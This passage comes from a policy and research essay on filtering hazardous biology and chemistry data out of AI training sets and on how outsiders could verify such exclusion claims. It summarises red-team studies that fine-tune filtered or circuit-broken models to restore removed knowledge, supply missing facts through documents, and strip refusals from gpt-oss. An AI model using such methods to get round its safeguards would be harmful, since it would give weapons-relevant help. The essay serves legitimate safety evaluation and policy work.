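If people replaced every AI model in a pipeline, the person signing the disclosure still couldn't read 10 trillion tokens and would have to rely on the reviewers' instructions, their records and spot checks. Even a small dataset built by people is hard to describe if the records are incomplete, as Gebru and colleagues found with a set of film reviews.

Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from missing records and unmeasured errors. A log could supply the missing records by storing, for each document, a fingerprint of the final text, the source or the model that wrote it, a reference to the prompt, and the version and score of each filter. At 200 bytes per document, a log of 23.6 billion documents would take up less than 5 terabytes and fit on one hard disk. Outsiders would still need a reason to believe that nobody had altered the log.

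Measuring errors takes more work, and automation adds to the difficulty because a single classifier makes the same mistake in every similar document. Human reviewers make different mistakes, so having two people read each document catches many of them. A smaller model that learns from the classifier's labels may copy its mistakes, and if related models write, filter and grade the text, they may all miss the same things. To measure these errors, specialists would have to judge a few thousand documents by hand, including some that every model had passed.

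A log of the text wouldn't reveal hidden signals either. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Software may also detect signals that readers can't see. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the changes such data would make to a model's weights correlated with the trait they had given the teacher model.

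A person who had read almost none of the data could sign a process claim covering both the synthetic and the web text if they had a complete log. If specialists had also measured the errors, that person could add an estimate of how much hazardous text remained. OpenAI may well keep such logs, but readers of its GPT-6 Astra summary cannot tell whether it does.

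## If the material was removed, is the model incapable?

A developer may have complete logs, a well-tested filter and good evidence that almost no hazardous text reached the model. To argue that the model is incapable, the developer must still show that it lacks knowledge of the subject and that this lack stops it from helping anyone build a weapon. Experiments with small language models give fair support for the first claim. The second is much harder to establish, because people can supply the model with the missing information.

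### What the filtered models didn't know

The most thorough experiment on this question is *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 and revised in 2026. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in how their training data was filtered, so any difference in their knowledge could be attributed to the filtering.

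The keyword list had 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on dangerous biology. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of documents in pre-training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in pre-training, but in the final stage it used the classifier to keep harmless documents. Even the version of the pipeline that used the most computing added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

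The researchers measured the models' knowledge with the biology part of WMDP. Its questions are harmless in themselves, but they cover facts that someone working on a biological weapon would probably need. To limit guessing from the wording of the options, the researchers used two stricter versions. For the multiple-choice version, they dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. For the completion version, they checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the options side by side. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

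| Model | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, completion | MMLU (a general exam) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On the completion version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the weakly filtered model kept half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, which could reflect either remaining knowledge or skill at multiple-choice tests. The researchers report no loss of unrelated abilities, which fits the results for the weak filter, but the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

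### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A model with a low score may still have the knowledge being tested, since some safety techniques hide knowledge without removing it. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model so that its internal activity is scrambled when a chosen subject comes up. When the researchers applied it to the unfiltered model, that model's biology scores fell about as far as the filtered models' had.

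They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken model soon regained its biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The Wikipedia text can't have supplied the biology, so that knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken model. This is probably the best evidence that removing documents can keep a model from learning what's in them.

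Circuit breaking failed early in the longer, hostile fine-tuning on papers about the tested subjects. The filtered models improved more slowly and still scored below the unfiltered model after about 10,000 steps. *Deep Ignorance* calls this resistance rather than robustness, because the researchers don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data.

The main obstacle to such an attack is getting the data. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. But nobody knows how good a dataset an attacker would need, and a mediocre collection of papers might provide most of the benefit.

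Developers may be able to make relearning harder by combining filtering with training that actively suppresses a subject. Glarou and Jaggi tested this combination on medicine with a model of 1 billion parameters. To get the model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, an attacker would need to train it on over 20 times as many tokens of such papers as they would if the developer had only filtered the data.

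### Looking up the missing facts

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of papers about dangerous biology, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. A filtered model connected to a search engine would get similar help whenever the search found the right paper.

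Circuit breaking was more useful here because it disrupts how the model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from. Adding it to a filtered model made the model much worse at answering from the abstract. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Someone who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that only answers questions about the text. This is much less plausible for an agent that can compare 50 papers, plan a series of experiments and work out why one failed. The missing facts may be the easiest part of the project to supply, and filtering leaves the model's general ability to reason and plan mostly intact.

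The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a library of dual-use research. A vaccine laboratory, for example, would then get most of the benefit of an unfiltered model, and the company could cut off access if someone misused it.

### What the test leaves open

WMDP measures knowledge of facts, while a weapons project also takes planning, practical laboratory skill and the ability to fix experiments that go wrong. Google DeepMind tests its own models with similar questions, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the information in them as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm. On that view, a low score is more informative than a high one, but only if the user can't provide the missing information.

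The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was also unusually well matched to the test, WMDP. Its keyword list and classifier both drew on papers from the same collection that WMDP's makers had used to write the questions. A developer filtering for real hazards would have to decide for itself what to look for, and would probably have fewer expert-labelled examples, so its filter might leave more hazardous knowledge in the model.

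The experiment shows that filtering can reduce what a model knows, but it couldn't test whether filtering makes a dangerous model safe, because even the unfiltered model was too weak to be much use to a weapons programme. The researchers stopped training it when it reached about 50% on the public version of WMDP, and they didn't train it to follow instructions.

### Does it work at larger scale?

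Nobody appears to have published a controlled repeat with a larger language model. That would require training at least two large models, one of them on data the developer considers hazardous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could afford this, but they have little commercial reason to publish the results.

Smaller experiments suggest that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow. Besides the results of Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues cite a study that found this in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. They also found it in their own protein models, which ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

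As Maiwald and colleagues' models grew, even those trained without viral proteins got better at predicting the effects of mutations in such proteins. They gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered models (95% confidence interval, 13% to 60%), so the gap between them widened. The filtered models presumably improved because they had learned general rules about proteins that also apply to viruses.

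A safety case depends on whether the model is below some dangerous level of ability, not on how far it trails an otherwise identical unfiltered model. If filtered models keep improving at about a third of the usual rate, a large enough one will eventually overtake a small unfiltered one. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter that kept this year's model below the dangerous level will do the same for next year's.

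### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2, a model of DNA, is the best-known case in which a developer said that a finished model had been trained without certain data and other researchers then tested the claim. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed it with several partners. It predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence much as a language model predicts the next token, and its larger version was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a peer-reviewed account of the model, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026.

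The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Arc Institute said in its announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, that it had excluded these pathogens and "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" to queries about them. The first claim is about what the training data contained, and the second comes close to claiming that the model is incapable of answering.

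In its developers' tests, Evo 2 had little ability to model the viruses excluded from its training data. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues reported in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model was poor at predicting those viruses' sequences. They also found no correlation between its predictions about mutations in the proteins of human viruses and laboratory measurements.

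Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained the smaller version of Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded. This partly restored the missing ability, including for a virus that was in neither round of training. On one test of mutations, the model improved from chance to slightly better than chance, still far below a specialised tool.

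Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also recovered some of the ability that excluding the data was meant to prevent. Before any further training, they examined the model's internal activity and found information about viral mutations that hadn't appeared in its ordinary output. The developers' exclusion claim may have been entirely accurate, and their test of the output was reasonable, but the model still held more relevant information than the claim or the test suggested.

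The effect was modest. When Wei and colleagues applied the same method to a language model that hadn't trained on genetic sequences, it reached roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score on mutations. Much of the signal therefore didn't depend on anything Evo 2 had learned about DNA. The researchers also say their results don't show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat, and that they aren't claiming data filtering is useless.

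Neither study had an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure how much of the lost ability had come back. Maiwald and colleagues could, because they had trained filtered and unfiltered versions of their protein models. Further training on the removed viral families restored almost all of the lost performance. Computing cost between $47 and $79 for the most expensive case, the model with 3 billion parameters.

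Biological labels made the exclusion in that experiment about as complete as any developer could achieve, but it still gave very little lasting protection. The much cruder filter in *Deep Ignorance* held up longer relative to other safeguards. Durability seems to depend less on how complete the removal is than on how easily an attacker can get the removed material, and a training-data disclosure doesn't show how easy that is.

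### Working out facts that nobody wrote down

A model might also infer a missing fact from the documents that remain. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No statement identified the place, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

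The researchers repeated this kind of test with other hidden facts:

- After training on individual coin flips, models could often state how biased the coin was.
- After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, they could often write down the mathematical function that connected them and calculate its inverse.

The models did this without writing out any reasoning. They did much worse when given up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them, so they had probably made the inference during training.

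The results don't transfer directly to weapons. The model in the city experiment already knew about Paris and only had to work out that the code name referred to it. It also had about 5,000 training examples for each hidden city, all designed to point to the answer. A laboratory protocol may contain dozens of quantities and conditions that people discovered by trial and error. If a developer removes it, the remaining documents may not contain enough information to reconstruct them.

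Inference was also unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and smaller models had more trouble with complicated patterns. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks given to both, and today's leading models are far more capable than either. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines the related ability to use facts from earlier training to explain patterns in later data. It also describes research in which models could identify the behaviour they were being trained to show.

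There is no direct evidence that a language model has reconstructed hazardous knowledge in this way after filtering. The closest evidence is the protein models' improvement on viruses they had never seen, but that concerns general patterns, not specific instructions. Inference is most likely to matter for facts that follow from ordinary science. A strong model might be able to work those out by reasoning at length when asked, even if it hadn't inferred them during training.

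### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its downloadable model, gpt-oss, its researchers tested what a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They first trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained it to do as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser, and did something similar for hacking.

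The fine-tuned model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

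OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how these results informed the decision to release the model. The company's safety advisers concluded that even this fine-tuning hadn't brought gpt-oss up to the High level. OpenAI also found that another downloadable model already scored as well, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests. That second finding concerns how much risk the release adds and doesn't show that the model is incapable. It also becomes a weaker safety argument if every developer uses it to justify matching the others.

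To filter hazardous content from gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI reused filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. To see whether the reduction had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology.

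This mainly tests the effect of the halving, so it doesn't show that filtering fails. A model can still learn a great deal of biology from half of a very large collection. Wallace and colleagues didn't train a version of gpt-oss without the hazard filter, so their results don't show what the filter achieved. They also suggest a more hopeful reading, that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

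The study doesn't depend on how well the filter worked. If the filter missed half the hazardous documents, whatever the model learned from them should have shown up in the tests. Wallace and colleagues would have missed that knowledge only if their tasks didn't require it or their training failed to bring it out. They also compared their results with models from mid-2025, and attackers now have better tools and stronger models for generating training examples.

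### How a safety case would use an exclusion claim

The published sketches of inability arguments, by Clymer and colleagues and in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, rely mainly on capability tests. The tree below breaks the main claim into smaller ones and adds claims about the training data to those tests.

The main claim is that, in any realistic setting, the model can't give meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon to the people the developer is worried about. It depends on four others:

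1. The developer has identified all the important ways in which a model could help.
2. The model lacks knowledge that each of them requires.
   - The filter ran on all the training data, including synthetic text.
   - Too little hazardous text got through to teach the model much.
   - The model hasn't worked out the missing facts from the rest of its data.
   - The model fails tests of this knowledge, however the testers ask.
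3. Users can't make up for what the model lacks.
   - It still fails when they give it documents or a search engine.
   - It still fails when they fine-tune it, with or without documents.
4. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail to help with a real project.

The table shows which claims three kinds of document could support. A "filter report" here means an account of the filter's definition, coverage, removals and measured recall. *Deep Ignorance* and its later version both note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content. The later version adds that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged whether the filtering succeeded.

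| Claim | Public summary | Filter report | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of ways to help is complete | No | No | No; this takes expert analysis |
| The filter ran on all the data | Partly, if the provider chooses to mention the filter | Yes, if the records are accurate | No |
| Too little hazardous text got through | No | Partly, as an estimate | Indirectly, by comparison with an unfiltered model |
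| The model hasn't inferred the missing facts | No | No | Partly |
| The model fails on its own | No | Weakly | Yes, for the tasks tested |
| It fails with documents or search | No | No | Yes, if testers provide them |
| It fails after fine-tuning | No | Weakly | Yes, up to the effort the testers made |
| The test tasks are a good guide to real projects | No | No | Partly, through trials with people |

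The EU's public summary partly supports only one claim in this tree. A filter report would support several, but a capability test bears on most of those claims and on others too. The only claim that a filter report can support and a test can't is that the filter ran on all the data. A developer needs that claim only if it bases its argument on the training data.

For a filtered language model with no other defences, the *Deep Ignorance* results contradict the claim about documents and search, at least where the user can find the right text. A developer would have to narrow its main claim. It could argue, for example, that the model adds little for people who don't already have specialist papers, or that the most dangerous details aren't available anywhere. Either argument would need evidence from outside the model, such as a search for the material by experts.

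Testing the final claim in the tree requires trials with people. Google DeepMind drew on early results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with either AI models or internet access alone. The trial used an older Gemini model, and the company treated the results as a useful signal, not proof. Such trials are slow and expensive, but they measure practical help much more directly than a written exam.

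### Do capability tests make data claims unnecessary?

Some developers already use tests alone to argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used multiple-choice and open-ended questions, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and testing by outside groups. It found that the model gave accurate information but generally not enough new or detailed guidance to make a low- or medium-resourced attacker much more capable. It concluded that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it didn't base that conclusion on any claim about training data.

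The case for this approach is that harm depends on what a model can do, however it gained the ability. A good test can detect knowledge that came from a missed document, an older model's synthetic text or the model's own inference, and the tester doesn't need to know which. Data claims can also mislead. OpenAI's gpt-oss was no worse at biology than o4-mini, but a reader who knew only that the company had halved some of its biology data might have expected it to be.

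The case for data claims is that testers can miss an ability that someone else finds a year later, when thousands of people have copies of an open-weight model. Evo 2's developers found no correlation in one of their tests, but Wei and colleagues later found a signal with a different method. A cleverer prompt can't extract knowledge that a model never acquired, so good evidence that the knowledge is absent should hold up better than a negative test result as testing methods improve.

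Black and colleagues accept that current tests are better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. They propose developing "rule-out" tests that are sensitive enough to detect a dangerous ability if the model has one. Rathi and Radford focus more on the data, and consider filtering it the safer option while safeguards added after pre-training remain weak. The two positions are compatible, since a developer can filter its data and also test the resulting model.

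Some simple arithmetic shows how data evidence could add to a test. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the model has a dangerous ability, and *m* the chance that the tests would miss it. If the tests find nothing and never raise false alarms, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor would put *p* at 30% for an unfiltered model and 10% for one with strong evidence of good filtering.

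| Chance that the tests miss a real ability | Remaining risk, unfiltered model | Remaining risk, well-filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 5.3% |

In this example, good filtering cuts the remaining risk by more than two-thirds in every row, and the absolute reduction is largest where the tests are weakest. Better tests also lower the risk, enough that a well-filtered model whose tests miss half of all dangerous abilities is riskier than an unfiltered model whose tests miss 5%.

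How far an assessor should lower *p* depends on the strength of the exclusion claim. A bare process claim should hardly change it, and a measured estimate of what remained should change it more. The best evidence would come from training two smaller models, one on data filtered with the developer's own filter and one on unfiltered data, and publishing the difference in their capabilities. This would test how the filter affects capability, and would be more informative than any description of the data.

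Tests therefore seem essential to arguing that a model is incapable, and data claims are a useful addition. Data claims are most useful for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw such a model after someone finds an ability the tests missed. But attackers can also freely fine-tune these models and connect them to any library, so even strong evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge at release supports only a limited claim about what it will be unable to do later.

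The arithmetic also assumes that the filter and the tests fail for different reasons. The same experts often define what counts as hazardous and choose the test tasks. If they overlook a route to a weapon, the filter will leave in the papers that describe it and the tests won't cover it. The filter and the test results would then appear to confirm each other despite sharing the same gap. The developer can reduce this risk by having a separate group of specialists design the tests without seeing the filter's definition.

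## Can an outsider check that the material was excluded?

A single document can prove that a training set contained hazardous material, but proving that it contained none requires accounting for every document in the set and showing that the model trained on nothing else. Thiel showed that LAION-5B contained illegal material with about a thousand confirmed images. If an investigator had instead checked a thousand of its 5.85 billion entries at random and found them all harmless, the rest could still have included illegal material.

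### Five levels of access

What an outsider can check depends on what they can see. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort data transparency into five levels, from written descriptions to the data itself. They don't discuss weapons material, but their levels apply to it easily enough:

| Level | What the outsider gets | What it could reveal about hazardous content |
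|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data's size, sources and processing | Whether the developer says it used a filter |
| 1b. Supply chain information | Suppliers, licences and collection methods | Whether the developer licensed, say, a virology archive |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes-or-no answer on whether a given document is in the data | Whether known hazardous documents are there |
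| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or a sample of it | An upper limit on the hazardous share, if the sample is random |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | The best estimate available, though it still depends on a definition and a search method |

Shen and colleagues also describe three gaps between what transparency laws are meant to achieve and what they do achieve. One of these, the specification gap, is the difference between a law's goal and the information it makes companies disclose. This gap is wide for hazardous content because checking an exclusion claim takes at least membership access, which no current policy requires. The EU's public summary and California's notice both stop at Level 1.

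Disclosure rules are poorly enforced when nobody checks whether the disclosures are accurate. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American nutrition labels, which helped inspire it. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators gave up on random testing. An inspector can buy a box of cereal and measure what's in it, but can't do the same with a private training set. The penalties may not deter anyone either, since a violation of California's unfair competition law, the likely route for enforcing AB 2013, costs up to $2,500.

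Even accurate disclosures may not change what companies do (the impact gap). After US law made sesame a declared allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting than for under-reporting. A developer required to disclose hazardous content could similarly write that its data "may include" some, which would protect the developer but give no one else useful information.

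### Asking the model

Most outsiders can only use the finished model. They can try to work out from its behaviour whether it trained on a particular document, which is called membership inference. In the simplest version, the tester measures how well the model predicts the document's text and how well it predicts similar documents it did not train on. Unusually good predictions for the document suggest that the model trained on it. In a stronger version, the tester trains imitations of the model with and without the document to learn what difference it makes.

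Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given document, can work on smaller models that see the same examples many times. A large language model typically reads each document once, among trillions of other tokens, so any one document leaves a very faint trace. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that under rigorous conditions existing methods did no better than random guessing on pre-training data. They work much better on fine-tuning data, and researchers are developing stronger attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes testing a whole dataset at once and adding up the weak signals from its documents. An auditor might therefore detect an entire virology archive more easily than a single paper.

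The tester also needs a clean comparison, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains why that is hard to get for text. Suppose an auditor compares virology papers from 2019, which might be in the training data, with papers from last month, which can't be. The model may predict the older papers better simply because hundreds of web pages discuss their findings. Near-copies make the result harder to interpret, since a model that wasn't trained on a paper may still have been trained on long extracts from it. If the model was trained on a paraphrase, it may have learned all of the paper's dangerous content even though the original wording looks unfamiliar. This is a serious problem now that developers rephrase trillions of tokens of web text.

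These weaknesses matter more for showing absence than for showing presence. Suppose a test flags 60% of the documents a model trained on and 50% of those it didn't. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model saw a certain protocol, a negative result should lower that estimate only to 44%. Even a perfect test would cover only the documents the auditor thought to try.

Getting the model to recite a document is usually better evidence that the document was in the training data. But a model can retain material that nobody manages to extract, so failure to recite a document doesn't prove it was absent. Even a successful recitation isn't quite conclusive, since Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced text even though their training data contained none of its word sequences.

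Publishers could make detection easier by planting a canary, a string of characters that appears nowhere else. If a model can complete the string, it almost certainly trained on a document containing it. In hazardous papers, a canary would help catch careless developers. It would do little if the developer first had another model paraphrase the papers, dropping the odd-looking string but keeping the science.

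### Searching and sampling the data

An outsider with access to the training data can search it. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data of its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in that data that match a model's answer word for word. A biosecurity researcher could use such a tool to see where a worrying answer may have come from. They could also search an open dataset for the titles, authors or key sentences of known hazardous papers.

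A search that finds nothing shows only that the strings searched for are missing. Shen and colleagues make this point about a US copyright case in which the court let data owners inspect OpenAI's training data. An inspector might look for exact phrases when the concern is any version of the text, including misspelt, paraphrased and translated ones. There is also no public list of hazardous documents to search for.

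Random sampling doesn't need a list. If specialists read a million documents chosen at random and find nothing hazardous, then by the 3/*n* rule given earlier, they can be 95% confident that the hazardous share is below about 3 in a million. In a collection of 15 billion documents, a share just below that would still mean nearly 45,000 hazardous documents. Reading the million sampled documents at two minutes each would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

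An AI model could do the first reading and pass anything suspicious to the specialists, but any hazardous documents it misses raise the limit. If it catches a share *r* of hazardous documents, a clean sample of *n* gives a limit of about 3/(*nr*). If *r* is 80%, the 45,000 becomes roughly 56,000. If the auditor has overestimated *r*, the true limit is higher still.

A better plan is to sample where hazardous documents are most likely to be. For the same amount of reading, auditors learn far more about the part of the collection that worries people most. Suppose subject labels put 1% of the collection, or 150 million documents, under biology and chemistry. If auditors find nothing hazardous in a sample of a million of those, they can estimate that the part contains at most about 450 hazardous documents. They would still need a separate sample from the other 14.85 billion, because labels can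 be wrong and a protocol can turn up on a hobbyist's forum.

All of this assumes that the auditors are sampling the data the model was trained on. A developer could delete a few thousand papers before the inspection, or leave out a dataset that another team added late in training.

### Tying the data to the model

Cryptography can guard against the later deletion of training documents. Changing even one comma in a file gives it a completely different cryptographic hash, or fingerprint. Before training, the developer fingerprints every document, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one remains. Publishing it commits the developer to the whole collection without revealing any of the documents.

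An auditor can later ask for a specific document, such as number 8,214,332,001. The developer hands it over with the fingerprints on the path from that document to the top of the tree, about 34 for 15 billion documents, and the auditor uses them to recompute the published value. If the developer has altered or swapped the document, the values won't match. The check takes very little computation. But a commitment alone doesn't show that the model trained on the collection, or that it trained on nothing else.

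Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to supply that link, which they call a proof of training data. It works as follows:

1. The developer computes a number from the fingerprints of all the data. That number determines both the model's random starting weights and the order in which it reads the data, so changing one character would reshuffle everything.
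2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints, which are copies of the weights.
3. Afterwards, it gives the checker the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The checker tests whether each checkpoint predicts the data it has supposedly just read unusually well. Models briefly overfit to recent data, so a fake checkpoint or a skipped batch tends to stand out.
5. The checker retrains any suspicious stretch and compares the results.

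The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, plus the compute for any retraining. Choi and colleagues tried them on language models of up to 1 billion parameters. The tests detected when a developer had skipped data or spliced two training runs together.

Secretly added data is the main worry for hazardous content, and it is harder to catch. The checker can't test for memorisation of documents nobody has mentioned. Adding 5% undeclared computer code to one stretch of training left a visible jump in the weights, and retraining exposed the addition. But Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few stretches. Ten thousand virology papers come to about 100 million tokens. If a developer divided a run of 10 trillion tokens into 1,000 stretches, the papers would make up only 1% of a stretch even if they were all in the same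 one. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents software that records a training run as it happens. For every update, the software stores fingerprints of the data batch and of the weights before and after, in a signed chain that is hard to alter later. It then replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change in the weights. On a 2-billion-parameter model, this made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory.

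Someone who has a particular text can use the method to check whether the model trained on it. The fullest set of checks requires access to the training data, but a narrower set needs only the finished model. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts researchers consider enough to poison a model. Their practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised checking program running on the developer's own machines, which is a strong assumption because the company employs many expert programmers.

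A low replay rate can miss small additions. If replaying 1% of updates were the only safeguard, a developer that cheated on 300 updates would have a 95% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). But at 10 million tokens per update, the 10,000 virology papers would fit into ten updates, and the chance would be under 10%. Replaying more updates would raise it but take more compute.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

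Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to show its data to the checker. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The developer commits to its data and weights, and software rewrites the training computation as an enormous set of equations. The developer then produces a short proof that the committed values satisfy the equations, which the checker can verify in seconds.

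Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a training run that took three months would take 250 years to prove on the same machines.

Some researchers have therefore tried to prove something narrower. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proof of a full training run computationally impractical for models of this kind, so they prove how well a finished model predicts passages chosen by an auditor. For a model of 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation they covered took just over two minutes. An auditor could choose passages from hazardous papers and get a trustworthy score without seeing the weights. The score would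 be evidence of the model's knowledge, but, as with membership inference, it would be hard to tell from it what the model was trained on.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic. In their design, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure in advance. Devices on the network fingerprint the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a training run. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer proves that it carried them out as declared. For a run as large as that of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate an overhead of 2% to 10%.

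Nobody has built this system. Its designers list 13 unsolved problems and think a working version is about three years away. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Its most relevant feature for hazardous content is that a developer could promise before training that a public classifier would flag no more than a stated share of its data. The developer could then prove this from a random sample while keeping the documents secret.

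Secure hardware is much faster. In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, then signs a statement identifying the program that ran. The checker has to trust the chip's maker. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and typically can't handle practical training of the largest models. They could be useful for a smaller job, such as running a classifier over the data after training.

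| Method | What the checker relies on | Cost | Largest language model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | The data, code and checkpoints | 1.3% of training, plus retraining | 1 billion parameters |
| Recorded training (Liu and Sharma) | A signed record, and the data for the fullest checks | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | A short proof | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion |
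| Zero-knowledge proof of a finished model's score | A short proof | About two minutes for 512 tokens | 13 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full pre-training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Proofs of random steps, and network devices | 2% to 10%, estimated | None |
| Confidential computing | The chip's signature and its maker | Low | Generally unsuitable for training the largest |

These methods can show which data a developer used, but not that the data was harmless. A perfect proof would be equally valid for a model trained on weapons manuals. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal for fingerprinting training data, states that its method guarantees only that the developer used the data they provided.

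Cryptographic proofs would still be very useful for process claims. With a commitment and a complete log, a developer could prove that version 3 of its filter had scored every document used in training, which would rule out forgotten datasets and skipped files. Checking a quantity claim also requires someone to judge which documents are hazardous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and model and later answers auditors' questions about them with proofs. An auditor could ask how many documents a hazard classifier flags. The answer would be an exact count of flagged documents, but it would leave out any hazardous documents the classifier missed.

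### What the AI Office can demand

In the EU, an inspector may not have to wait for the developer's cooperation. *Article 91* allows the European Commission to request the documentation that providers must keep, plus "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That could include a filter's logs, the number of documents it removed, or perhaps a sample of the data. Providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

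The word "compliance" limits this power, because the AI Act has no general duty to keep lawful hazardous papers out of training data. If Company B states in its public summary that it removed papers on making viruses more transmissible, the Commission can ask for evidence that the statement is accurate. If Company A says nothing about biology and has no systemic-risk duties, the Commission probably has nothing to check.

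The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model either to assess compliance, if the information from Article 91 isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The second ground suits hazardous content better, since the office can investigate a risk without first suspecting a breach. The office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

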